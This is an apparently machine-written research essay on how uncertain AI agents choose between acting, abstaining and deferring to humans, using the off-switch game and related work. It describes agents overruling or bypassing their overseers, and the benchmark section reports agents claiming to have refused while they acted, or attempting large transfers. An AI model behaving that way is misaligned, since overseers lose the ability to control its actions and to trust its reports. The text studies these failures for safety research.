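|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.030 | Defer every case | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 0.046 | Defer 87%, act in 13% | 0.040 |
| 0.90 | 0.062 | Defer 77%, act in 23% | 0.048 |
| 0.80 | 0.094 | Defer 62.5%, act in 37.5% | 0.059 |
| 0.70 | 0.126 | Act in 80%, abstain in 20% | 0.064 |

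If the designer bars hedging, the agent defers when h is above about 0.84 and otherwise acts. A Bayesian agent that puts half its probability on each end of the range defers only when h is above 0.95. A maximin agent still abstains. An agent that follows the interval rule still defers, whatever h is. At h = 0.70, acting in 65% of cases and abstaining in the rest does better in every state than deferring, so this agent again chooses a dominated option.

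The designer cannot get h from the log, because the log never shows how the other option would have turned out. Suppose, as before, that half of the untried failures resolved unaided, so that 62% of all logged failures ended well. In those cases the engineers' choice cannot have been the worse one. In the other 38%, the alternative might have worked or might also have failed. The engineers' choice was therefore at least as good as the alternative in anywhere from 62% to 100% of failures. If the designer takes that share as a guide to h, the range includes both 0.73 and 0.89. A minimax-regret agent that guards against the worst h as well as the worst t would use 0.62 and never ask.

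### Delay, overload and habit

Waiting for a human's answer may delay a repair until it is too late. Suppose the human is always right, but the repair comes too late for a share w of the failures. When the repair would have helped, deferring has a regret of 0.03 + wt. At t = +0.32, this exceeds 0.064 once w is above about 11%.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) treats the timing of a handover as part of the decision. Deferring too late can cause irreversible harm, and deferring too early burdens the expert. At each step, the method compares handing over now with waiting one more step, allowing for later handovers in both cases. It repeats the comparison under many models of how patients respond, sampled from a posterior. The agent defers if handing over now is better by more than a fixed margin in a large enough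 share of the models. Since the models are learned from clinicians' past decisions, hidden confounding could bias the comparison.

The loss from asking also depends on how often the agent asks. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) studies an algorithm that sends some posts to human reviewers. In its model, these posts wait in a queue, so the algorithm's choices determine the delay. The usual models assign a fixed loss to each deferral and assume an immediate answer.

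Suppose the repair agent's loss from handing over a case is 0.03 when a single reviewer is busy half the time, and that this loss grows in proportion to the time a case takes to get through review. In the standard model with random arrivals and review times, that time is proportional to 1/(1 − b), where b is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The loss reaches 0.064 when the reviewer is busy about 77% of the time, and 0.15 at 90%. If many copies of the agent each assume a loss of 0.03, together they can hand over enough cases to push the actual loss far above 0.03.

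People's accuracy can also change after deployment. In one simulation in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), the human's accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps, and the performance of methods that do not model fatigue drops sharply. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests experts who drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing and are not always available. An agent can track such changes more easily if the right answer eventually becomes known. After a repair, nobody learns what would have happened without it, so the agent could miss a fall in h from 0.90 to 0.60.

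Approval can also become a habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. This does not prove carelessness, since most of those requests are probably safe. Anthropic also cites the figure in support of a product that asks less often. The Decoder reports that users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. If a human approves everything without looking, deferring has a payoff of t − 0.03, and acting without asking would have a higher payoff in every state.

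### The off-switch game

An agent that can bypass its overseers also needs a reason to ask them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this choice. An agent can take an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent wants to maximise the human's payoff but is uncertain about U. Write A(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E for an average under the agent's beliefs. The agent's incentive to wait is

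Δ = E[A(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth max(U, 0), so

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 in every state. If the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, Δ is strictly positive, even if the agent is highly confident that the action is good. This is because waiting prevents some harm compared with acting and gains some benefit compared with switching off.

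When U is the repair's effect t, Δ is the value of knowing the sign of t. For a Bayesian with an evenly spread prior, that value is 0.008. The incentive to wait usually fades as an agent learns more about U, but here it stays at 0.008 however long the repair log gets.

The theorem also applies to agents that don't maximize expected value, as long as their decision rule respects dominance. If the human makes no mistakes and waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, waiting dominates both alternatives, so the agent has no reason to bypass the human. Waiting has zero regret under minimax regret. Under maximin, it ties with switching off because both have a worst payoff of 0.

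With a fallible human, waiting no longer dominates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the case in which the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v:

Δ = v × E[A′(U)] − |m| × P(correction)

A′, the slope of the approval curve, measures how closely the human's choices follow U. The human makes a correction by overruling the agent's best guess. The first term is the gain from the human's knowledge, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if the corrections were unrelated to U. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality.

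A designer might try to strengthen the incentive by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the agent less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the human is the only source of information in their game. If there were other sources, an agent might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

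*The Oversight Game* (2025) contains the off-switch game as a special case, but it creates the incentive through rewards from which the agent learns when to ask. In the repair example, a reward of more than 0.022 for asking would make the Bayesian with the even spread defer despite the 0.03. The designer would have to set the reward high enough that the agent asks questions, but low enough that it doesn't ask more than the reviewers can handle.

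### Two reasons not to ask

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent uncertain about human preferences will not necessarily defer to humans, because it may not value learning or may doubt that it will learn what people prefer.

The first reason applies to agents with sets of priors, as in the sensor example, and to agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes. It also applies to expected-value agents that doubt their own updating. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents can only approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced agent would know this. Suppose the repair agent has an even spread and can ask a perfect human, with no penalty for asking. It does better not to ask if there is more than about a 6% chance that a fault would make it do the opposite of what the answer supports.

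Neth illustrates the second reason with an assistant called Rob, which is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob's beliefs about what the booking is worth to her spread evenly from −10 to 90, so booking without asking averages 40. If Alice's answers are always right, asking averages 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability e, because Rob mishears her or because she is hiding or mistaken about what she wants. Asking and obeying then averages

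0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

which is below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%. Above that rate, Rob books the hotel without asking.

Rob still satisfies every condition of Good's theorem on free evidence. The theorem applies to an agent that hears the answer and then makes its own choice, whereas an agent that defers follows the answer. At an error rate of 2%, obeying Alice averages about 39.7, and listening before choosing averages 40. Listening doesn't lower Rob's average, but it gives Alice no control over the booking, because Rob would book the hotel even if she refused.

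Which of Neth's objections applies therefore depends on how the system handles the human's answer. If the system carries out the human's choice automatically, the agent has a reason to avoid asking when answers may be misleading, but an aversion to information gives it no such reason because it never reconsiders. If the agent decides for itself after hearing the answer, the objection about aversion to information applies instead. An agent with a set of priors may refuse to listen, while an expected-value agent will listen and may then overrule the human.

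When the system enforces the human's answer and asking carries no penalty, human error affects the four positions differently. In the repair example, the Bayesian with the even spread asks only if h is above about 94%. In some cases, a minimax-regret agent asks whenever the human is right more than half the time. A maximin agent abstains if there is any chance that the human will approve a harmful repair. An agent that follows the interval rule asks regardless of what it believes about the human. This prevents it from reasoning its way out of oversight, although it looks like a defect when measured by regret.

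Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior should not defer to someone whose answers mislead it. But the off-switch game was supposed to make deference safe without anyone having to specify the right objective, and if answers can mislead, the designer has to specify the right prior instead. Partial identification makes this harder because the logged data never correct the prior about untried cases. Neth also argues that even rare failures to defer matter when an action is irreversible.

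Some unreliable answers are still useful. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), an agent buys a forecast from an expert and corrects it before using it. For example, a weather model that always predicts too high a temperature is useful once the agent learns how much to subtract. The agent can learn this because it sees the true temperature after every round, even when it has not bought a forecast. The repair agent sees only the result of the option it took, so it could not learn to correct an engineer's judgement in this way. Correcting that judgement would also mean overruling the engineer.

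### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes a rational human, free feedback and shared payoffs.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The agent has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the agent knows which type it is. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

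| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. On version 1.0, running code of unknown type averages −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it averages +2, so the human agrees. The overall average is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the human answers as before, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

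With the human's answers fixed, the second plan gives the same result as the first in three of the four states and a better one in the fourth, where the agent has legacy code and the computer runs version 1.0, so its advantage does not depend on averaging. An expected-value agent prefers the second plan, and maximin and minimax regret give no reason to prefer always asking. An agent that follows the interval rule would always ask, because the payoff lies between −1 and +3 for legacy code and between −5 and +5 for modern code. This keeps the human in charge at an average loss of 0.75.

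In this example, the loss disappears if the agent can tell the human which type of code it has. The human then approves exactly the two combinations that work, and always asking averages 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it observes, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. Partial improvements can backfire, however. In some games, allowing the agent one extra message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

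Giving the human more information can also make the agent defer less. In a variant with three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks if the human can see only the first digit. If the human can see the full version number, the agent runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The extra information lets them avoid the worst combination of code and version without blocking any others, but only if the agent asks solely about the dangerous type of code.

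The engineers and the repair agent are in a similar position. The engineers notice things that nobody recorded, while the agent may have seen patterns in a million log entries. Garber and colleagues' results suggest giving the engineers all of the agent's evidence, because asking them may not be worthwhile if they get only a short summary.

### Can asking become rare?

Reviewers can supervise more agents if each agent needs them less over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent can safely ask for less help. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable catastrophe in that round, and the product of the probabilities for the chosen actions is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.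 Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent also needs some link between cases. Write M(x) for the mentor's action at x and S(x, y) for the safety of action y at x. Plaut and colleagues assume that

|S(x, M(x)) − S(x, M(x′))| ≤ K × distance between x and x′

for some constant K. What the mentor did in one case is then nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar case.

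Even so, no algorithm can safely let its questions become rare on every problem. If the share of rounds in which an algorithm asks a question falls to zero, there are problems on which its regret approaches 1 as T grows. On those problems, the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and the agent can't use an answer in one section to learn about the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. If there are also far fewer sections than rounds, the small risks add up. Suppose K = 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, with about 31,600 sections. It takes the risky action in nearly half of the rounds, with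 an average risk of about 8 in a million each time. The probability that it gets through all million rounds safely is about 2%. With 10,000 questions in 100 million rounds and a million sections, the probability is about 4 in a million. A section where the agent never asked resembles the untried failures in the repair log, because the agent can't learn from rounds in other sections which action is safe there.

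Asking can become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Statisticians measure this simplicity by the Littlestone dimension or the VC dimension, which describe how many arbitrary patterns of choices a class can produce. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough. So is a finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. The algorithm combines two ideas:

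1. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy, asks at random in a small share of rounds and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor. This limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do.
2. It also asks whenever the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar case. This limits how dangerous each departure can be.

Suppose the inputs have n dimensions and the agent treats two as similar when they are within ε^(1/n) of each other. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the agent makes at most about Tε mistakes, each adding at most Kε^(1/n) to the risk. The total is

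K × T × ε^(1 + 1/n)

With a suitable ε, this total shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is slower than T. Regret and the number of questions per round therefore both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent needs no prior, and the guarantee covers the worst case, as under minimax regret, but it measures regret against the mentor's choices rather than the best ones.

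In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards while their actions permanently change what happens next. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and an agent without help cannot tell which is which. In their proof, they first turn a standard learning algorithm that always receives the right answer into one that receives it only when it asks. They then have the algorithm also ask in unfamiliar states, which makes the total risk of catastrophe shrink to zero. Finally, they show that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much per step as the mentor.

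The last step splits the agent's shortfall into a part from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and a part from choosing worse actions in those states. Together they are at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe regret from the second step. Since that bound shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), the total shortfall grows no faster than a constant times T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the shortfall per time step goes to zero.

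The number of questions grows at the same rate, which is barely slower than T when n is large. Ignoring constants, the bound allows questions in about 3% of a million steps if n = 1, but in 53% if n = 10. In the latter case, that share would fall to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. The paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use and suggests that an initial data set could greatly reduce the number of questions.

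### What the mentor must be like

Both results assume a mentor who always answers in time and never changes policy. A tired reviewer or an overloaded queue breaks these assumptions. The agent must also recognise unfamiliar cases perfectly, which remains an open problem in machine learning. Because the guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, an agent that learns from a careless mentor can satisfy them and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

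For the repair log, the most doubtful assumption is that the mentor's choice depends only on what the agent can see. This assumption fails under hidden confounding. Two failures may look identical to the agent, but the engineers may treat them differently because of an unrecorded noise or smell. In Gao and Yin's small example, where the human relies on such a feature, an agent that gradually stopped asking would lose at least 0.2 per case, however long it had watched the human. The agent could safely ask less only if someone recorded what the human notices.

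## Which rule do trained agents follow?

A decision rule affects safety only if agents come to follow it. Developers train most current agents on an objective, such as maximising average reward, rather than programming them with a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent's behaviour in new situations then depends on what it happens to learn. The choice of objective can matter a great deal, but training an agent on an objective that resembles one of the four positions may not make it choose that way.

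### Training for average reward or for worst-case regret

An agent can stay capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that pursues the proxy goal of reaching the corner earns almost as much as one that pursues the true goal of reaching the cheese.

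Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. Ignoring the small discount for longer routes, a mouse that always heads for the corner gets an average reward of 0.99, and one that always heads for the cheese gets 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can produce either mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of mazes after deployment, the mouse that heads for the corner averages only 0.05.

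Their first theorem generalises this example. Each maze is a level. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a constant C, and non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A share α of the levels drawn in training are distinguishing, as are a larger share β of those drawn in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the highest average return in training, yet in deployment it is best for the proxy and falls short of the best true return by more than βC.

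The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows only that such a policy passes the training test. Whether training produces it depends on what the network learns most easily.

The second theorem concerns worst-case regret, which is a policy's average regret when an adversary chooses the distribution of levels to make it as large as possible. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest any policy can achieve, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best, however rare distinguishing levels were in training. This follows because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore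 at most ε on every distribution, including the one in deployment. In the example, the adversary can always pick a maze with the cheese away from the corner, where the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1, even if the adversary doesn't know in advance what the proxy is.

The deployment levels must be available during training, and the reward in them must be correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may misspecify rewards in these rare cases.

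The repair example fails this condition. In the maze, the designer is unsure which levels the agent will meet but knows the reward in each one, but in the repair log, nobody knows how the untried cases would have turned out, and the agent cannot see the true effect t. The paper extends the second theorem to agents that cannot see everything about their level, with a weaker guarantee. The permitted shortfall grows by the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest achievable regret in deployment. In the repair example, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.064 without a human to ask. If the true effect is +0.32, the lowest achievable regret in deployment is zero, so the theorem permits a shortfall of 0.064, exactly what an agent loses by repairing 80% of failures.

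A designer could train a repair agent in a simulator that gives each level its own value of q, the success rate in the untried cases, and hides it from the agent. If q were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent trained for average return would tend to act, while one trained for worst-case regret would tend to defer to a human who knows the answer. Training for average return would require the designer to specify the distribution of q.

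Even successful regret-based training does not make an agent reason by minimax regret. A mouse trained this way goes to the cheese when it can see the maze, as it would after average-reward training with enough distinguishing levels. This behaviour does not show how the mouse would choose if it could not see where the cheese was.

### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theorems in three tasks on 13-by-13 grids: the corner task, one in which the cheese usually sits on a dish, and one in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the key task, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%.

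Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mixture. The regret-based methods store 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them. The simpler method can only reuse levels drawn from the mixture, while another, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones.

With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the proxy until the share of levels distinguishing the proxy from the intended goal reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Every regret-based method generalised correctly at 1% in the corner task. ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, provided it could calculate the best possible return in each level exactly.

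That calculation is rarely available outside a small grid. The practical version estimates regret by comparing the agent's latest return with its highest return so far in the same level. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by luck, and a level it has always played badly can appear to have little regret. The simpler method also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because it had too few to reuse. When its edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even if the original mixture contained none.

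Longer ordinary training helped only a little. In the dish task, increasing it from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps corrected the mouse's behaviour at a share of 1 in 1,000, but most regret-based methods still did better at lower shares. Even ordinary training was somewhat robust at small shares when the researchers encoded the dish in one channel of the mouse's input instead of six.

Training for the highest worst-case return failed altogether. An adversary that minimises return can choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so training in them can't improve the mouse's policy. Similarly, maximin can't rank plans that all have the same disastrous outcome in one possible state. In the corner task, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the store for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the mazes generated with the cheese in the corner.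 The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An adversary that maximises regret avoids unsolvable mazes because every policy has zero regret in them.

### Language-model agents that should have stopped

Many agents that act on people's behalf are language models with access to tools such as email and bank transfers. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 such agents recognise when not to act. They count an agent as abstaining if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification, so "abstaining" here is closer to deferring than to silently keeping the status quo.

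The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task has one change that makes it wrong to do so, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

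| Agent | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The models, all available by May 2026, ranged from GPT-4o, which had the lowest paired score at 33.0%, to GPT-5.5. Newer models may score quite differently, and their scores are hard to predict from the trends within model families. Across generations, the Claude models improved at abstaining by 13 percentage points and the Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

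Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average paired score of 28%, and missing tools the easiest, at 67%. Agents were no more careful with tasks that required changing something (58.5% correct abstention) than with tasks that only required a report (61.8%). Under any rule that weighs the harm from a mistake, an agent should abstain more readily when it could do lasting damage.

Some agents acted before noticing the reason to stop. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have abstained), the agent took the critical action or gave the requested answer but claimed to have held back. On tasks that changed something, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten of the runs where they should have abstained. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and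 failed only because the simulated balance was too low.

Failing to look for evidence explains only part of the problem. In 74% of failures on tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output and continued anyway. Better estimates of the bounds would not help such an agent unless something forced it to use them before acting.

Liu and colleagues compare their benchmark with two concurrent studies. Han Luo, Bingbing Wen and Lucy Lu Wang adapted existing shopping, computer-terminal and question-answering tests so that some tasks became impossible, and measured whether and how quickly agents stopped. Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian proposed a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the instructions, the evidence or the agent's authority is insufficient, then sends the case for clarification, limited checking or handover. They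 evaluated it on 144 scenarios. Like the interval rule, the checkpoint doesn't depend on the agent deciding that help is worthwhile. Liu and colleagues' benchmark covers more reasons to stop and detects agents whose actions contradict what they say, but it doesn't enforce anything.

All of these tests require a correct answer. When the bounds on an effect contain zero, a benchmark's answer key would have to be based on one of the four positions.

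### Known and unknown odds

Another approach is to check whether an agent's choices fit together as a stated standard requires. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses a single number to measure how closely choices follow expected utility. At zero, the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urn bets, varying each model's randomness setting. The method detected a systematic effect of that setting in two of the four combinations of model and task.

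Helzner's model assumes expected utility throughout, so it does not test for ambiguity aversion. The agent's choices gave a quite precise estimate of the sensitivity number but poor estimates of the agent's beliefs and utilities, because different combinations of the two produce similar choices. For example, an agent may avoid a risky repair because it thinks harm is likely or because it strongly dislikes harm. Any test for ambiguity aversion would face the same difficulty.

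In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested directly for ambiguity aversion in small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. The models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mixture, where drawing a red ball would win a prize, for example $30. Most models chose the urn with the known mixture almost every time, a far stronger aversion than people typically show. One Olmo model mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, which made it look neutral at first. When the prompts stated all the odds, models that reasoned before answering followed expected value much more closely than models that did not.

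These choices are consistent with maximin, but also with other rules. The known urn has an expected prize of $15, while the unknown urn's could be anywhere from $0 to $30. An expected-value agent that expects an even mixture in the unknown urn is indifferent between the two. A minimax-regret agent is also indifferent, because the largest regret is $15 for either urn. Either agent could choose the known urn to break the tie. An expected-value agent might also prefer the known urn because it suspects that red, the only winning colour, is scarce in the unknown one.

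The test would be more informative if the unknown urn paid $33 and the agent were offered a bet on red and, separately, a bet on black. A maximin agent would still pick the known urn both times. An expected-value agent would pick the unknown urn at least once, because it prefers that urn for any colour it considers more than about 45% likely, and at least one of the two colours must be. A minimax-regret agent would pick the unknown urn both times, because its largest possible regret is $15 with the unknown urn and $18 with the known one.

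Tak and colleagues also found that the aversion to the unknown urn was easy to shift. Adding a pattern associated with sadness to the internal activity of two of the models made them choose the unknown urn more often. A prompt describing sadness had the opposite effect on the main model, slightly increasing its preference for the known urn. If interventions like these can change which urn an agent prefers, its choices in one set of prompts are weak evidence that it follows a stable rule.

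In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put six questions about preferences, including Ellsberg's problem, to 12 models from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 era and earlier. They asked each question 100 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer, which departs from expected utility, on five of the six questions. Claude 3 Opus did so on four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three. Larger and newer models answered these questions more like humans, but they answered questions about beliefs more rationally. Telling models to act as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers about preferences by only about 4 percentage points. Only Ellsberg's problem involves unknown probabilities, so the totals are better evidence of a general departure from expected utility than of ambiguity aversion.

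People also vary more than Ellsberg's example suggests. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found in *Ever since Ellsberg* that subjects' choices were as consistent with expected utility when some probabilities were unknown as when all were known. Unknown probabilities left more room for other models to explain the choices, and individuals differed considerably.

### An experiment that would separate the rules

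None of these studies tests whether an agent recognises that data only bound an effect, or which rule it then applies. The repair example could test both.

For the first, the experimenter gives the agent a log of a million failures in which engineers tried the repair in 60% of cases and it worked in 55% of those. As before, half of all failures resolve unaided, and deferring to a human who knows the sign of the effect loses 0.03. In one version, the engineers chose at random which failures to repair, so the effect is +0.05 and an agent should act under all four positions. In the other, nobody recorded why they chose the failures they did, so the effect could be anywhere between −0.17 and +0.23. A maximin agent then abstains, while a minimax-regret agent, an agent following the interval rule and a Bayesian with an evenly spread prior all defer. An agent that acts in both versions has probably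 mistaken +0.05 for the effect in the second. Since a sufficiently optimistic Bayesian would also act in both, the experimenter should ask the agent to state the range as well.

The second test gives the agent the range, so that an error in deriving it cannot hide which rule the agent follows. The agent is told that the effect is either −0.08 or +0.32 and that it must treat all failures alike, so it cannot hedge. It faces four situations. The last includes the component swap that earlier reversed the minimax-regret agent's choice, which has a payoff of +0.30 if the repair would do harm and −0.40 if it would help.

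| Situation | Bayesian, 20% chance of harm | Bayesian, 50% | Bayesian, 95% | Maximin | Minimax regret | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring loses 0.03 | Act | Defer | Abstain | Abstain | Defer | Defer |
| Deferring loses 0.10 | Act | Act | Abstain | Abstain | Act | Defer |
| No human available | Act | Act | Abstain | Abstain | Act | Abstain |
| No human, swap available | Act | Act | Swap | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

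Each column has a different pattern, so the four choices together can distinguish rules that agree in a single situation. The second row also checks for a basic error, which is deferring when that option is dominated. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that decision theorists agree that choices should respect dominance.

In the last row, acting is better than abstaining if the probability of harm is below 80%, and swapping is better than abstaining if it is above about 57%. No single probability therefore makes abstaining the best choice, so an agent that abstains here is not maximising the average payoff.

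Such an agent might still be maximising expected utility with a strong dislike of losses, and Helzner's results are a reason to expect this ambiguity. Repeating the four situations with a stated probability of harm would help to separate a dislike of losses from a response to the unknown probability. If the agent also abstains in the last row when the prompt gives the probability of harm as 50%, the unknown probability is not the reason.

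The experimenter could measure the agent's beliefs separately by adapting a design from *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), in which models choose between a chance of $100 stated as a percentage and one described in words. A ticket that pays $100 if the repair does harm would replace the chance described in words. The percentage at which the agent switches between the two options shows how likely it considers harm. A second ticket would pay if the repair helps. The two switching points add up to 100% for an expected-value agent and to less for a cautious agent with a set of priors. The original prompts told models not to reason before answering, but reasoning changed behaviour considerably in the work by Tak and colleagues, so the experimenter should run the test with and without it.

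Running the test on agents with a known rule would show whether it works. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent designed to maximise the worst case. It chooses between two arms of a gambling machine. The chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and may change over time or respond to the agent's choices. The agent prefers the second arm, whose worst case is better, and does not switch even if the first keeps paying more. If the test failed to classify this agent as maximin, its result for a language model would be weak evidence of which rule the model follows.

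The experimenter should run the situations in a simulated service and record what the agent does with its tools, since the agents in the study by Liu and colleagues sometimes acted while claiming to have refused. Repeated runs with varied wording would show whether the pattern is stable and would allow a test for hedging in a version that permits it. Without a human, an agent that repairs 80% of failures could be hedging or inconsistent. If it follows minimax regret, lowering the upper end of the range from +0.32 to +0.08 should reduce that share to 50%.
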